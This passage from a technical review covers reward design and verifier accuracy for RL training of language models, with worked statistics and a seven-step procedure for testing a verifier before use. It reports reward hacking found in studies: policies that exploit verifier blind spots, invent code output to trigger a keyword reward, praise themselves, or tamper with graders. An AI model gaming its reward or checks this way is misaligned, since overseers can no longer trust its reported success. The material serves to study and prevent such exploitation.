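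The bound also doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the base policy on both proxy and goal, yet the bound never rises above zero. The bound is most useful as a reason to trust small changes more than large ones.

### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Partial progress usually correlates with success, so shaping signals can fail in the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, which estimates how promising it is. For every step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

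$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of $T$ steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 in every final state, the adjustments total $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy therefore gets the same total adjustment from a given start, so the best policy stays the best even if the potentials are poor estimates. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that finite-length runs need this final potential of 0.

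Suppose a coding agent's potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 once it has found the bug and 0.8 once it has written a fix. With no discounting, the agent receives +0.5, then +0.3, and then −0.8 when the run ends. These rewards give the agent an early signal that it is on the right track, but they sum to zero. The agent also can't increase its total by losing and regaining progress, because each loss subtracts as much as the next gain adds.

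Rubric points usually work differently, because the judge scores a finished response and the policy keeps the points. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows that potential-based shaping over a whole response reduces to a bonus on the finished response if the potential of the bare prompt is 0. But the finished response is the final state, where the potential should also be 0, which leaves no bonus. The paper claims that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the cancellation argument alone doesn't establish this.

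Rewarding a policy with credit that it keeps can change which policy is best. Suppose a solved task earns 1 and an unsolved attempt that meets the rubric earns 0.5. An approach that solves the task 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 0.4. An approach that always meets the rubric but never solves the task averages 0.5, so training favours it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. Bonuses for every step can be worse, because they may reward an agent for taking longer to finish.

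The guarantee also has conditions that are easy to break. *Length Value Model* (2026) points out that the shaping reward must use the same discount factor as the main reward. Converting an arbitrary bonus into potential-based form can change the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a conversion method that later researchers found had this problem. Even correct shaping preserves the best policy only under the main reward, so if that reward comes from a test suite that accepts a wrong patch, the wrong patch still earns full reward.

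## How accurate does a verifier have to be?

Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs are correct, and that a verifier accepts 95% of the correct outputs and 10% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones. Only 51% of the outputs it accepts are correct, even though about 90% of its verdicts are right. If its false-positive rate were 1% instead of 10%, it would accept only 9 incorrect outputs, and 91% of the accepted outputs would be correct.

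A verifier with a 10% false-positive rate may still work well as a reward. Whether the policy can learn to trigger the verifier's errors matters more for training than how many errors it makes.

### Accepting outputs

If $b$ is the share of outputs that are correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{b \times \mathrm{TPR}}{b \times \mathrm{TPR} + (1-b) \times \mathrm{FPR}}$$

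The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. The table shows the result for a TPR of 95%.

| Correct outputs before filtering | FPR of 10% | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |

A filter therefore has to be most accurate on the tasks where the policy is weakest. Fixing false negatives hardly helps. If the verifier in the first example accepted every correct output, the share would rise only from 51% to 53%.

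How much you can trust a verifier's acceptances depends on how often the agent succeeds. On the runs labelled by outside annotators, the Universal Verifier accepted 8% of failed runs and 69% of successful ones. At those rates, if an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks, 95% of the runs that the verifier accepts are real successes. If the agent succeeds on only 10%, 49% of the accepted runs are.

### Drawing again until something passes

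Sampling until an output passes does not make up for a weak policy. In the first example, each draw has a 9.5% chance of being correct and accepted, a 9% chance of being bad and accepted, and an 81.5% chance of being rejected. These chances stay the same after a rejection, so an output that passes has a 9.5/18.5, or 51%, chance of being correct, no matter how many draws came before it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit and measured it on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the ground truth. Programs that passed the original tests were less likely to be correct if they came from weaker models. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy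 on a single attempt, so they could not match GPT-4o with any amount of resampling. The effect came largely from a subset of exercises with poor tests.

Resampling can also increase the share of passing outputs that are wrong when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy is right 50% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same verifier as in the first example. Most easy tasks get a passing output within a few tries, so the extra tries go to the hard tasks, where most passing outputs are wrong.

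| Tries allowed per task | Correct outputs per 100 tasks | Wrong outputs per 100 tasks | Share correct | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 7.5 | 76% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 41.7 | 17.5 | 70% | 24.1 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 35.9 | 57% | 12.3 |
| Unlimited | 49.6 | 50.4 | 50% | −0.8 |

If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after three tries and leave the remaining tasks unsolved. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty of up to 8, and treated computation as free. The best number of tries was often below 10, and it could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones, breaking the prompt's naming and length rules more often.

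A developer can get past the limit only by changing the policy or the verifier. Adding a second verifier with the same error rates, and requiring both to accept, would raise the share in the first example from 51% to 91% if their errors were independent. Running the same test suite twice would not raise it. If the verifier gives a score, the developer can also raise the threshold for acceptance, but this helps only if it removes a larger fraction of the accepted bad outputs than of the accepted good ones. It fails when exploits have the highest scores, as they did in the best-of-n example. In *ROC-n-reroll* (2025), Dorner and colleagues later studied how verifier errors affect resampling.

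### When a noisy reward still points the right way

In the first example, nearly half of the rewarded outputs are wrong, but GRPO still suppresses bad outputs on average because it compares outputs within a group. A correct output earns the reward 95% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. In a large group where 10% of outputs are correct, the average advantage is therefore about +1.97 for a correct output and −0.22 for a bad one.

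Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a general result. The difference in average advantage between correct and wrong outputs is

$$E[A \mid \text{correct}] - E[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives a wrong output, and the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong approach, then $p$ changes at the rate

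$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The other factors are never negative, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If the true-positive rate is higher than the false-positive rate, wrong outputs become rarer. If it is lower, they take over. The change also stops when $p$ is 1, because a policy that never produces a correct output gives training nothing to reinforce.

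The derivation assumes that updates are small and that groups are large enough for averages to describe them well. It also assumes that errors are random, so that every wrong output has the same chance of earning a reward. The two rates may change over time, but Rad and colleagues held them fixed in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, flipped the test verdicts at random, and measured how many of 594 other problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

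| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The paper's other claim, that noise affects how fast a model learns but not its final performance, has less support. After 1,410 steps, all the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about the final result.

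The two runs with a $J$ of 0.3 also show that $J$ alone does not determine the speed of learning. When the policy is mostly wrong, a verifier with a high false-positive rate rewards a large share of the group, which raises $\sigma$ and shrinks the advantages. At the untrained model's accuracy, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 for the run with only false negatives and 0.68 for the run with only false positives, which fits the better result with false negatives. The paper instead connects the result to its formulas for late training, but those predict the opposite, with faster convergence when there are no false negatives.

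### How much random noise is tolerable?

The most encouraging figures come from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and measured the average share of tests it passed on 90 others. The model scored 0.890 late in training with a clean reward, and stayed within 1 percentage point of that with noise rates of 5% to 20%. The loss was about 2 points at 30% noise and much larger at 40% and above.

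These averages are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not establish that the loss is less than a point. The intervals also account only for variation between training runs, not between problem sets.

The type of noise was also unusually mild. With a given probability, the researchers flipped every test result for every output in a group at once. Within such a group, the ranking is exactly reversed, so every advantage changes sign. If this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average advantage is

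$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

Ignoring clipping (GRPO's limit on the size of updates), the average update at 20% noise points in the same direction as it would without noise and is 60% as large. The researchers also redrew the noise each time a problem came up, so errors on the same problem tended to cancel out over repeated visits.

Flipping individual outputs does more damage than flipping whole groups because it scrambles the ranking inside the group. In a group of eight, a 10% chance of flipping each output leaves all eight verdicts intact only 43% of the time. The final score was 0.884 with clean training, 0.883 with 10% of whole groups flipped, and 0.863 with 10% of individual outputs flipped. The result for individual outputs comes from only two runs.

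Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a model that read the code and predicted which tests the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of what the smaller judge accepted was wrong. The falling score and rising reward look like reward hacking, although there was only one run per judge, and the researchers did not identify what the policy had learned to exploit.

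### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to adjust the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the verdict $\tilde{R}$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \mathrm{FPR}}{1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}}$$

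where FNR is the false-negative rate. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted output gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A correct output then averages exactly 1, because the verifier accepts it 80% of the time, and a wrong one averages exactly 0. When the two error rates add up to nearly 1, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rewards become very large and unstable.

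The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update for each accepted output by FNR and the update for each rejected output by FNR − 1. In the same example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0 for correct outputs and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works entirely by making wrong outputs less likely.

GRPO's normalisation removes any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards, so it would cancel the backward correction if a developer fed it the corrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update, after the normalisation step. This complicates the comparison with uncorrected training, because some of the benefit may come from changing the size of the updates.

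In a test on mathematics problems, a rule-based script checked the answers, and a small model rechecked a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate the script's false-negative rate. The table shows two models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 12.6 |
| Rule-based script | 31.6 | 15.9 |
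| Model as judge | 27.0 | 8.7 |
| Script, with a model rechecking rejections | 30.1 | 14.1 |
| Script, with rechecking and forward correction | 33.7 | 17.3 |

The forward correction gave the best average for all four models in the study. Rechecking without the correction did worse than the script alone for three of them, perhaps because the model doing the rechecking accepted some wrong answers that the script had rejected.

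One of Cai and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with the threshold at $J = 0$. They added errors with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the format of the answer. $J$ was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, so training should have helped. Without a correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6, while the forward correction raised it to 31.9. A positive $J$ therefore doesn't guarantee that training will help in practice, at least when errors depend on the content of the output.

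Neither correction can identify which verdicts are wrong. Both treat every accepted output alike, so an incorrect program that always passes its tests gets the same corrected reward as a correct one.

### Errors that repeat

In the first example, the verifier accepts each bad output with 10% probability. Now suppose it always accepts one kind of bad output, which makes up 10% of the bad ones, and always rejects the rest. The false-positive rate, the true-positive rate and $J$ are unchanged. But bad outputs of that kind now have an advantage of about +2.10, higher than the +1.97 of correct outputs, because the verifier rejects 5% of the correct ones. Training will make this kind of bad output more common, and the false-positive rate will rise with it.

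In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors like this under controlled conditions. They trained two small models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. They then added one type of error at a time to the verifier.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
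|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of correct ones, at random | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

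Systematic false negatives mostly just slow learning, because the policy can learn to avoid them. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. This works only if the verifier accepts some way of answering. If it rejects every answer in a subject, the policy can't learn that subject from it.

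Systematic false positives do more harm because the policy learns to produce the outputs that trigger them. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every output then earned the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and its accuracy stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. But the model began writing code in order to use the word "python", and it made up the code's output, so it got −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Training reinforced the invented results along with the word.

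To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues took outputs from the model before training and measured the average advantage, according to a perfect verifier, of those that contained a trigger. Among the many three-token phrases they tried, common ones that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, and common ones that tended to appear in right answers led to a stall. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually faded. That last result may not hold in longer runs. These runs lasted only 500 steps, and Wang and colleagues' policies took more than 450 to start exploiting self-praise, which was also more common in bad answers.

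A verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, made strictly fewer errors than one that accepted both, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the policy steadily away from the true answer, which stays in the middle of the accepted range when errors fall on both sides.

Using a perfect verifier every tenth step mostly prevented a stall, but the researchers had to use one every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

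### A test with a real suite

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas Zhang studied the errors that a widely used test suite already contains. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, in two versions that differed only in the tests that supplied the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Zhang ran each version five times for 400 steps and specified the main analysis in advance.

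The weak tests did little measurable harm. On 292 other tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the stronger suite did better by only 0.20 percentage points. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set beforehand. But training raised scores by only about 2 points with either suite, so the weak tests could still have removed about a third of the benefit.

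The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests, but there was no comparable gain on the other tasks.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 outputs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About half (47.57%, interval 36.4% to 60.5%) contained real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the task ruled out. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the figure depends on what counts as a bug. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

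An audit before training could predict where the errors would occur. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of reward that later went to programs that failed the extra tests. On the tasks the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst tasks would have removed about half of the rewards given to programs that failed the extra tests.

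The audit takes little computation, but it requires a second, stricter test suite. It also describes the untrained model, so it can predict later errors only if training doesn't create new ones. Training apparently didn't create new errors in this experiment. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes.

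The audit gave similar results on two other small models, with rank correlations of 0.70 (1 billion parameters) and 0.81 (1.3 billion). Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and found no growth in the errors, although the test could easily have missed a modest rise in the smaller model.

### Which errors matter

Zhang's false positives were as persistent as Egashira and colleagues', so persistence alone can't explain why only the planted errors led to a stall or a collapse. A likelier explanation is the number of tasks on which the same habit earns a reward. Writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, so each success made the policy more likely to write it on the others. A wrong program that passes three weak tests earns a reward on one task and usually doesn't help the policy pass the next. On the task where the weak tests accepted the most buggy programs, all 55 were different.

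The same explanation fits the growing exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics, where one habit could earn credit on many prompts. By this reasoning, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate could be a worse reward than a test suite with a 15% rate if the judge's errors all come from the same weakness.

None of these studies tests that explanation directly. A direct test would compare verifiers with equal error rates, some whose errors can be triggered by one habit across many tasks and others whose errors are confined to single tasks. Zhang's models were also small, and the programs were short. A stronger policy might find general ways to pass weak tests, as the agents did when they tampered with graders, and a long task offers more chances to look for them. The experiment most relevant to current practice would be to train two copies of a large coding agent on the same tasks,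 one with the original tests and the other with repaired tests, and compare them on a test suite that neither had seen.

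## How can a proxy be tested before it is used for reward or acceptance?

A developer can test a verifier in seven steps before relying on it. The first five compare its verdicts with more trusted verdicts on outputs that nobody has optimised against it. The last two add optimisation pressure, first through best-of-n and then through a short training run. Later steps take more resources, so a verifier that fails one step needs repair before the next.

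Suppose, for example, that the verifier is a judge with a rubric that scores summaries of rental contracts for tenants.

### 1. Fix the reference measure and the pass mark

Two housing lawyers could provide the reference measure by independently deciding whether each summary is good enough to send to the tenant. Before seeing any results, the developer should also write down how accurate the verifier has to be, because it is tempting to accept whatever accuracy it reaches. If the developer uses some of the lawyers' labels to improve the judge's prompt, others must be set aside for testing.

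Experts disagree too, which limits the accuracy a test can demonstrate. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers judged whether work by AI agents, such as financial models and slide decks, met 2,464 rubric criteria. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. With labels from only one banker, even a perfect verifier would probably have seemed wrong on a few percent of the criteria. The experts should also finish labelling before they see the verifier's verdicts, since some annotators of the Universal Verifier's runs changed their labels after reading its reasons.

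The lawyers need to judge each summary as a whole as well as mark the rubric's criteria. The bankers marked only criteria, so their labels can help find a judge that misapplies a rubric, but not a rubric that omits something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the trained model did better on the rubric, but its answers got worse overall.

### 2. Label what the current policy produces

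Next, the developer samples summaries from the policy that will be trained or filtered, and the lawyers label them. A public test set is a poor substitute because it contains other models' answers to other prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs for the training prompts, so its accuracy on other material may be misleading.

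Dücker and colleagues' results show how much a verifier's accuracy can depend on the material it grades from. Archipelago, an existing verifier, extracts text from the files that an agent has changed and has a model grade each criterion from that text. It wrongly rejected about 10% of the criteria that agents had met on the banking tasks, and about 50% on a second set of tasks, which involved managing calendars, messages and bookings. The extracted text probably didn't capture the state of the applications, which is needed to tell whether an agent has sent a message, for example.

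For a reward, the sample should include several outputs per prompt, because GRPO compares outputs to the same prompt. Four summaries of each of 100 contracts give 600 same-prompt pairs, while one summary of each of 400 contracts gives none. It also helps to label a separate sample of the verifier's highest-scoring outputs, since selection and training favour those.

These labels describe the current policy. Zhang's audit of 16 programs per task predicted later errors well, but only because training created few new errors.

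### 3. Measure agreement at the level where the signal will be used

A verifier can do well at ranking models and badly at ranking individual outputs, as the Qwen team's static judge for web pages did. The table compares its verdicts with people's on the eight models and 671 tasks in *The Verification Horizon*:

| Judge model and prompt | Rank correlation across models | Pairs of models in the right order | Agreement on individual comparisons |
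|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 24 of 28 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 36.1% |

The third column follows from Kendall's tau, a second rank correlation the team reports. Qwen3.6-Max's seemingly clear advantage at ranking models comes from only one pair of models. On individual comparisons, it agreed with people less often than Qwen3.7-Plus did.

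If every comparison had a winner, agreement of 34–41% would be worse than tossing a coin, and a judge that bad should rank the models in roughly the reverse order. The figures therefore almost certainly treat a tie as a third possible verdict. The team also counted only 15,698 of the 18,788 comparisons that 28 pairs of models on 671 tasks would make. If either the judge or the people, but not both, called a tie in 40% of the comparisons, and the team counted those as disagreements, the judge agreed with people on 57–69% of the rest, which would be noisy but usable. Anyone reporting such a figure should give the number of ties separately.

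A judge that is unreliable on single pages can still rank models well when its verdicts are averaged over many tasks. Suppose it prefers the better of two models on only 55% of tasks. If its errors are independent, it will prefer that model on a majority of 671 tasks about 99.5% of the time.

A reward has to rank one policy's attempts at the same prompt. Random errors mainly slow learning, but a more serious problem is that a judge can rank models correctly for reasons that don't help it rank one model's attempts. For example, if the better models all use a recognisable page layout, a judge that favours that layout will rank the models well, but the layout won't help it identify which of sixteen pages from one model has a broken form. Even the 34–41% figure comes from comparing different models' pages. For a reward, the most relevant figure is how often the verifier correctly orders two outputs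 from the same policy for the same prompt.

Some outputs are equally good, and a reward should score them equally. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is wider than the spread among the correct answers. This matters more with GRPO, which rescales the scores within each group of answers. If all sixteen answers in a group are correct and their scores run from 0.90 to 0.92, training will still reinforce the ones that happen to score higher.

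An acceptance test gives a pass-or-fail verdict on each output, so there the developer can use Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Rosset and colleagues used for the Universal Verifier. Dücker and colleagues' own verifier, Gandalf, provides an example. It is an agent that works in the same environment as the agent it grades, where it can open the original spreadsheets and run code on a copy of them. The table compares its verdicts with the final human labels, averaged over three runs with Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

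| | Humans: met | Humans: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf: met | 1,522 | 115 | 1,637 |
| Gandalf: not met | 111 | 716 | 827 |
| Total | 1,633 | 831 | 2,464 |

Gandalf and the humans agree on 1,522 + 716 criteria, or 90.8%. If both had given out the same numbers of "met" and "not met" at random, they would have agreed on

$$p_e = \frac{1637}{2464}\cdot\frac{1633}{2464} + \frac{827}{2464}\cdot\frac{831}{2464} \approx 0.554$$

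so kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.908 - 0.554}{1 - 0.554} \approx 0.79$$

A verifier that marked everything as met would agree with the humans 66.3% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The two bankers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, so Gandalf comes close to human agreement. The comparison isn't exact, because the bankers' kappa is based on labels from before the senior review and Gandalf's on labels from after it.

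Kappa also depends on how many outputs are bad. If only 5% of the criteria were unmet and Gandalf made each kind of error at the same rate as before, its kappa would fall from 0.79 to 0.51. So a developer can't compare kappas measured on two policies' outputs without knowing how often each policy fails.

### 4. Report the two kinds of error separately

From the same table, Gandalf wrongly accepted 115 of the 831 unmet criteria (13.8%) and wrongly rejected 111 of the 1,633 met ones (6.8%). These rates change a lot with the model that does the judging:

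| Verifier and model | F1 | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.702 | 35.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's main measure is F1, a single score for how well a verifier identifies unmet criteria. Gandalf's F1 is slightly lower with GPT-6.1-Sol than with Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference is within the margin of error. With GPT-6.1-Sol, Gandalf rejects more than twice as many met criteria but accepts only about a fifth as many unmet ones, so a developer choosing a filter would probably want GPT-6.1-Sol.

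Instructions can also change the balance between met and unmet verdicts. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions, the share of criteria it marked as unmet rose by 2.2 percentage points, with no clear change in F1.

Some reports measure only one kind of error. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI tests verifiers for computer use agents. It reports that the programmatic verifiers agreed with the model judge on 99.5% of the items the judge passed. This shows that the programs rarely reject what the judge accepts, but not how often they accept what the judge rejects.

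Breaking the errors down by type also helps, because a policy trained against the proxy may be able to exploit a weakness on one type of criterion across many tasks. Gandalf was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that involved checking a stated figure, but on 15.4% of those that involved tracing a value from one file to another and 16.1% of those about visual presentation.

Dücker and colleagues' 2,464 verdicts come from 24 agent runs, one per task, and a single broken spreadsheet can cause many criteria to fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 2,464. The team also didn't train an agent against Gandalf, so the error rates describe agents that had no chance to adapt to it.

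### 5. Submit work that is known to be bad

A random sample of outputs may not include the laziest or strangest ones that could score well, so the developer should write some and submit them to the proxy. For the contract summaries, these could include an empty page, the tenant's request copied back, the first page of the contract, a general description of rental contracts, and an otherwise good summary with the wrong rent.

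Shi and colleagues found that when the checks were weak, a blank template or an unedited original file could score over 80%. Some checks gave credit for text copied from the prompt, and others accepted an unstructured list of numbers that happened to include the right ones. Shi and colleagues don't say how common these faults were.

Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 programmatic verifiers, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. They then changed the most important number in the finished work for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 tasks' verifiers failed the corrupted version, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but the number was only one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by just 0.4% to 10.7%. They recommend adding a hard gate, so that a document fails if its most important number is wrong, whatever its other scores.

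The developer should submit known-good work as well. One of Scale's judges gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that extracted the text had left out the charts. The judge still marked the chart items as correct, although its output said that it couldn't verify them. After the team added a model that could read the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The developer should also submit good work done in an unusual way. In a calendar task from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, an agent that scheduled the meeting slightly differently could get zero, the same score as an agent that did nothing.

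Submitting the same file more than once shows how noisy the judge is. Scale's production judge scored three identical copies 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. In a GRPO group, the copies would have received different advantages.

These submissions can prove that an exploit exists, but they can't give a false-positive rate, because the developer chose them. For a rate, the developer needs a random sample of the policy's bad outputs. If the verifier's true false-positive rate is $f$, it rejects all $n$ of them with probability $(1-f)^n$. To rule out a rate of $f$ or higher with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05, so

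$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-f)}$$

The table also shows how many bad outputs the developer needs if the verifier accepts one of them:

| False-positive rate to rule out | None accepted | One accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The lawyers have to label about 750 summaries to find 299 bad ones if 40% of the policy's summaries are bad, or about 3,000 if only 10% are.

Requiring a perfect record can fail a verifier that is good enough. A verifier that accepts 1% of bad outputs, well below the 5% limit, still has a 45% chance of accepting at least one of 59 bad outputs. If the developer instead plans to test 93 bad outputs and allow one mistake, the chance of failing this verifier drops to 24%.

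The calculation assumes that the outputs are independent, so ten summaries of one contract with the same fault shouldn't count as ten separate outputs. The sample can also miss rare exploits. If 1% of bad outputs are of a kind that always fools the verifier, a sample of 59 bad outputs has a 55% chance of including none of that kind.

### 6. Raise n on a fixed policy

Best-of-n sampling can find rare exploits because it keeps the output that the verifier scores highest. The developer leaves the policy unchanged, draws many summaries of each contract, and has the lawyers grade the top-scoring summary from samples of n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. If the lawyers' grades rise with n, higher verifier scores still mean better summaries. If the grades fall while the verifier's scores keep rising, the proxy has stopped working, as it did in the earlier example with one exploit in a hundred outputs.

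The developer doesn't need new draws for each n. Suppose there are $N$ summaries of a contract, sorted from the lowest verifier score to the highest, and $g_i$ is the lawyers' grade for the summary in position $i$. If the verifier chooses from $n$ of them drawn at random, the expected grade of its choice is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_i$$

The fraction is the probability that summary $i$ is selected, which requires the other $n-1$ draws to come from the $i-1$ summaries that score lower. For four summaries with grades of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, ordered from lowest to highest verifier score, the expected grade is 0.475 at n = 1, 0.533 at n = 2, 0.450 at n = 3 and 0.300 at n = 4. The summary with the highest verifier score has a grade of only 0.3, so increasing n raises the expected grade at first and then lowers it below its n = 1 value. In practice, the developer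 would average this curve over many contracts.

For a filter, this step tests the verifier in almost exactly the way the developer will use it, and it shows where to cap n. For a reward, a rising curve is weaker evidence, because choosing the best of 64 draws corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.2, and a long training run can move the policy much further. Best-of-n also selects only from what the policy already produces. If an exploit appears once in 10,000 summaries, 64 draws for each of 100 contracts have about a 47% chance of including it. Reinforcement learning can start making the exploit more common after sampling it just once.

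### 7. Run a short pilot

Finally, the developer trains a copy of the policy against the verifier for a limited number of steps. The lawyers then compare summaries from before and after training without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new summary in 60% of 200 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which is good evidence of improvement.

The developer should also remeasure the false-positive rate on the new policy's bad summaries. If it has risen, the policy is learning to make the mistakes that the verifier misses, even if the summaries have improved overall so far. A very short pilot would have been enough to reveal this in Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses.

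Other problems appear much later, as self-praise did in Wang and colleagues' runs. When the Qwen team trained a coding agent without monitoring it for shortcuts, the share of tasks it solved legitimately fell sharply late in training, even though its overall pass rate could remain high. A pilot can therefore show that a verifier is unsuitable, but a good pilot result doesn't show that the verifier will stay reliable in a run many times as long.

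### Does accuracy on a fixed test set predict training results?

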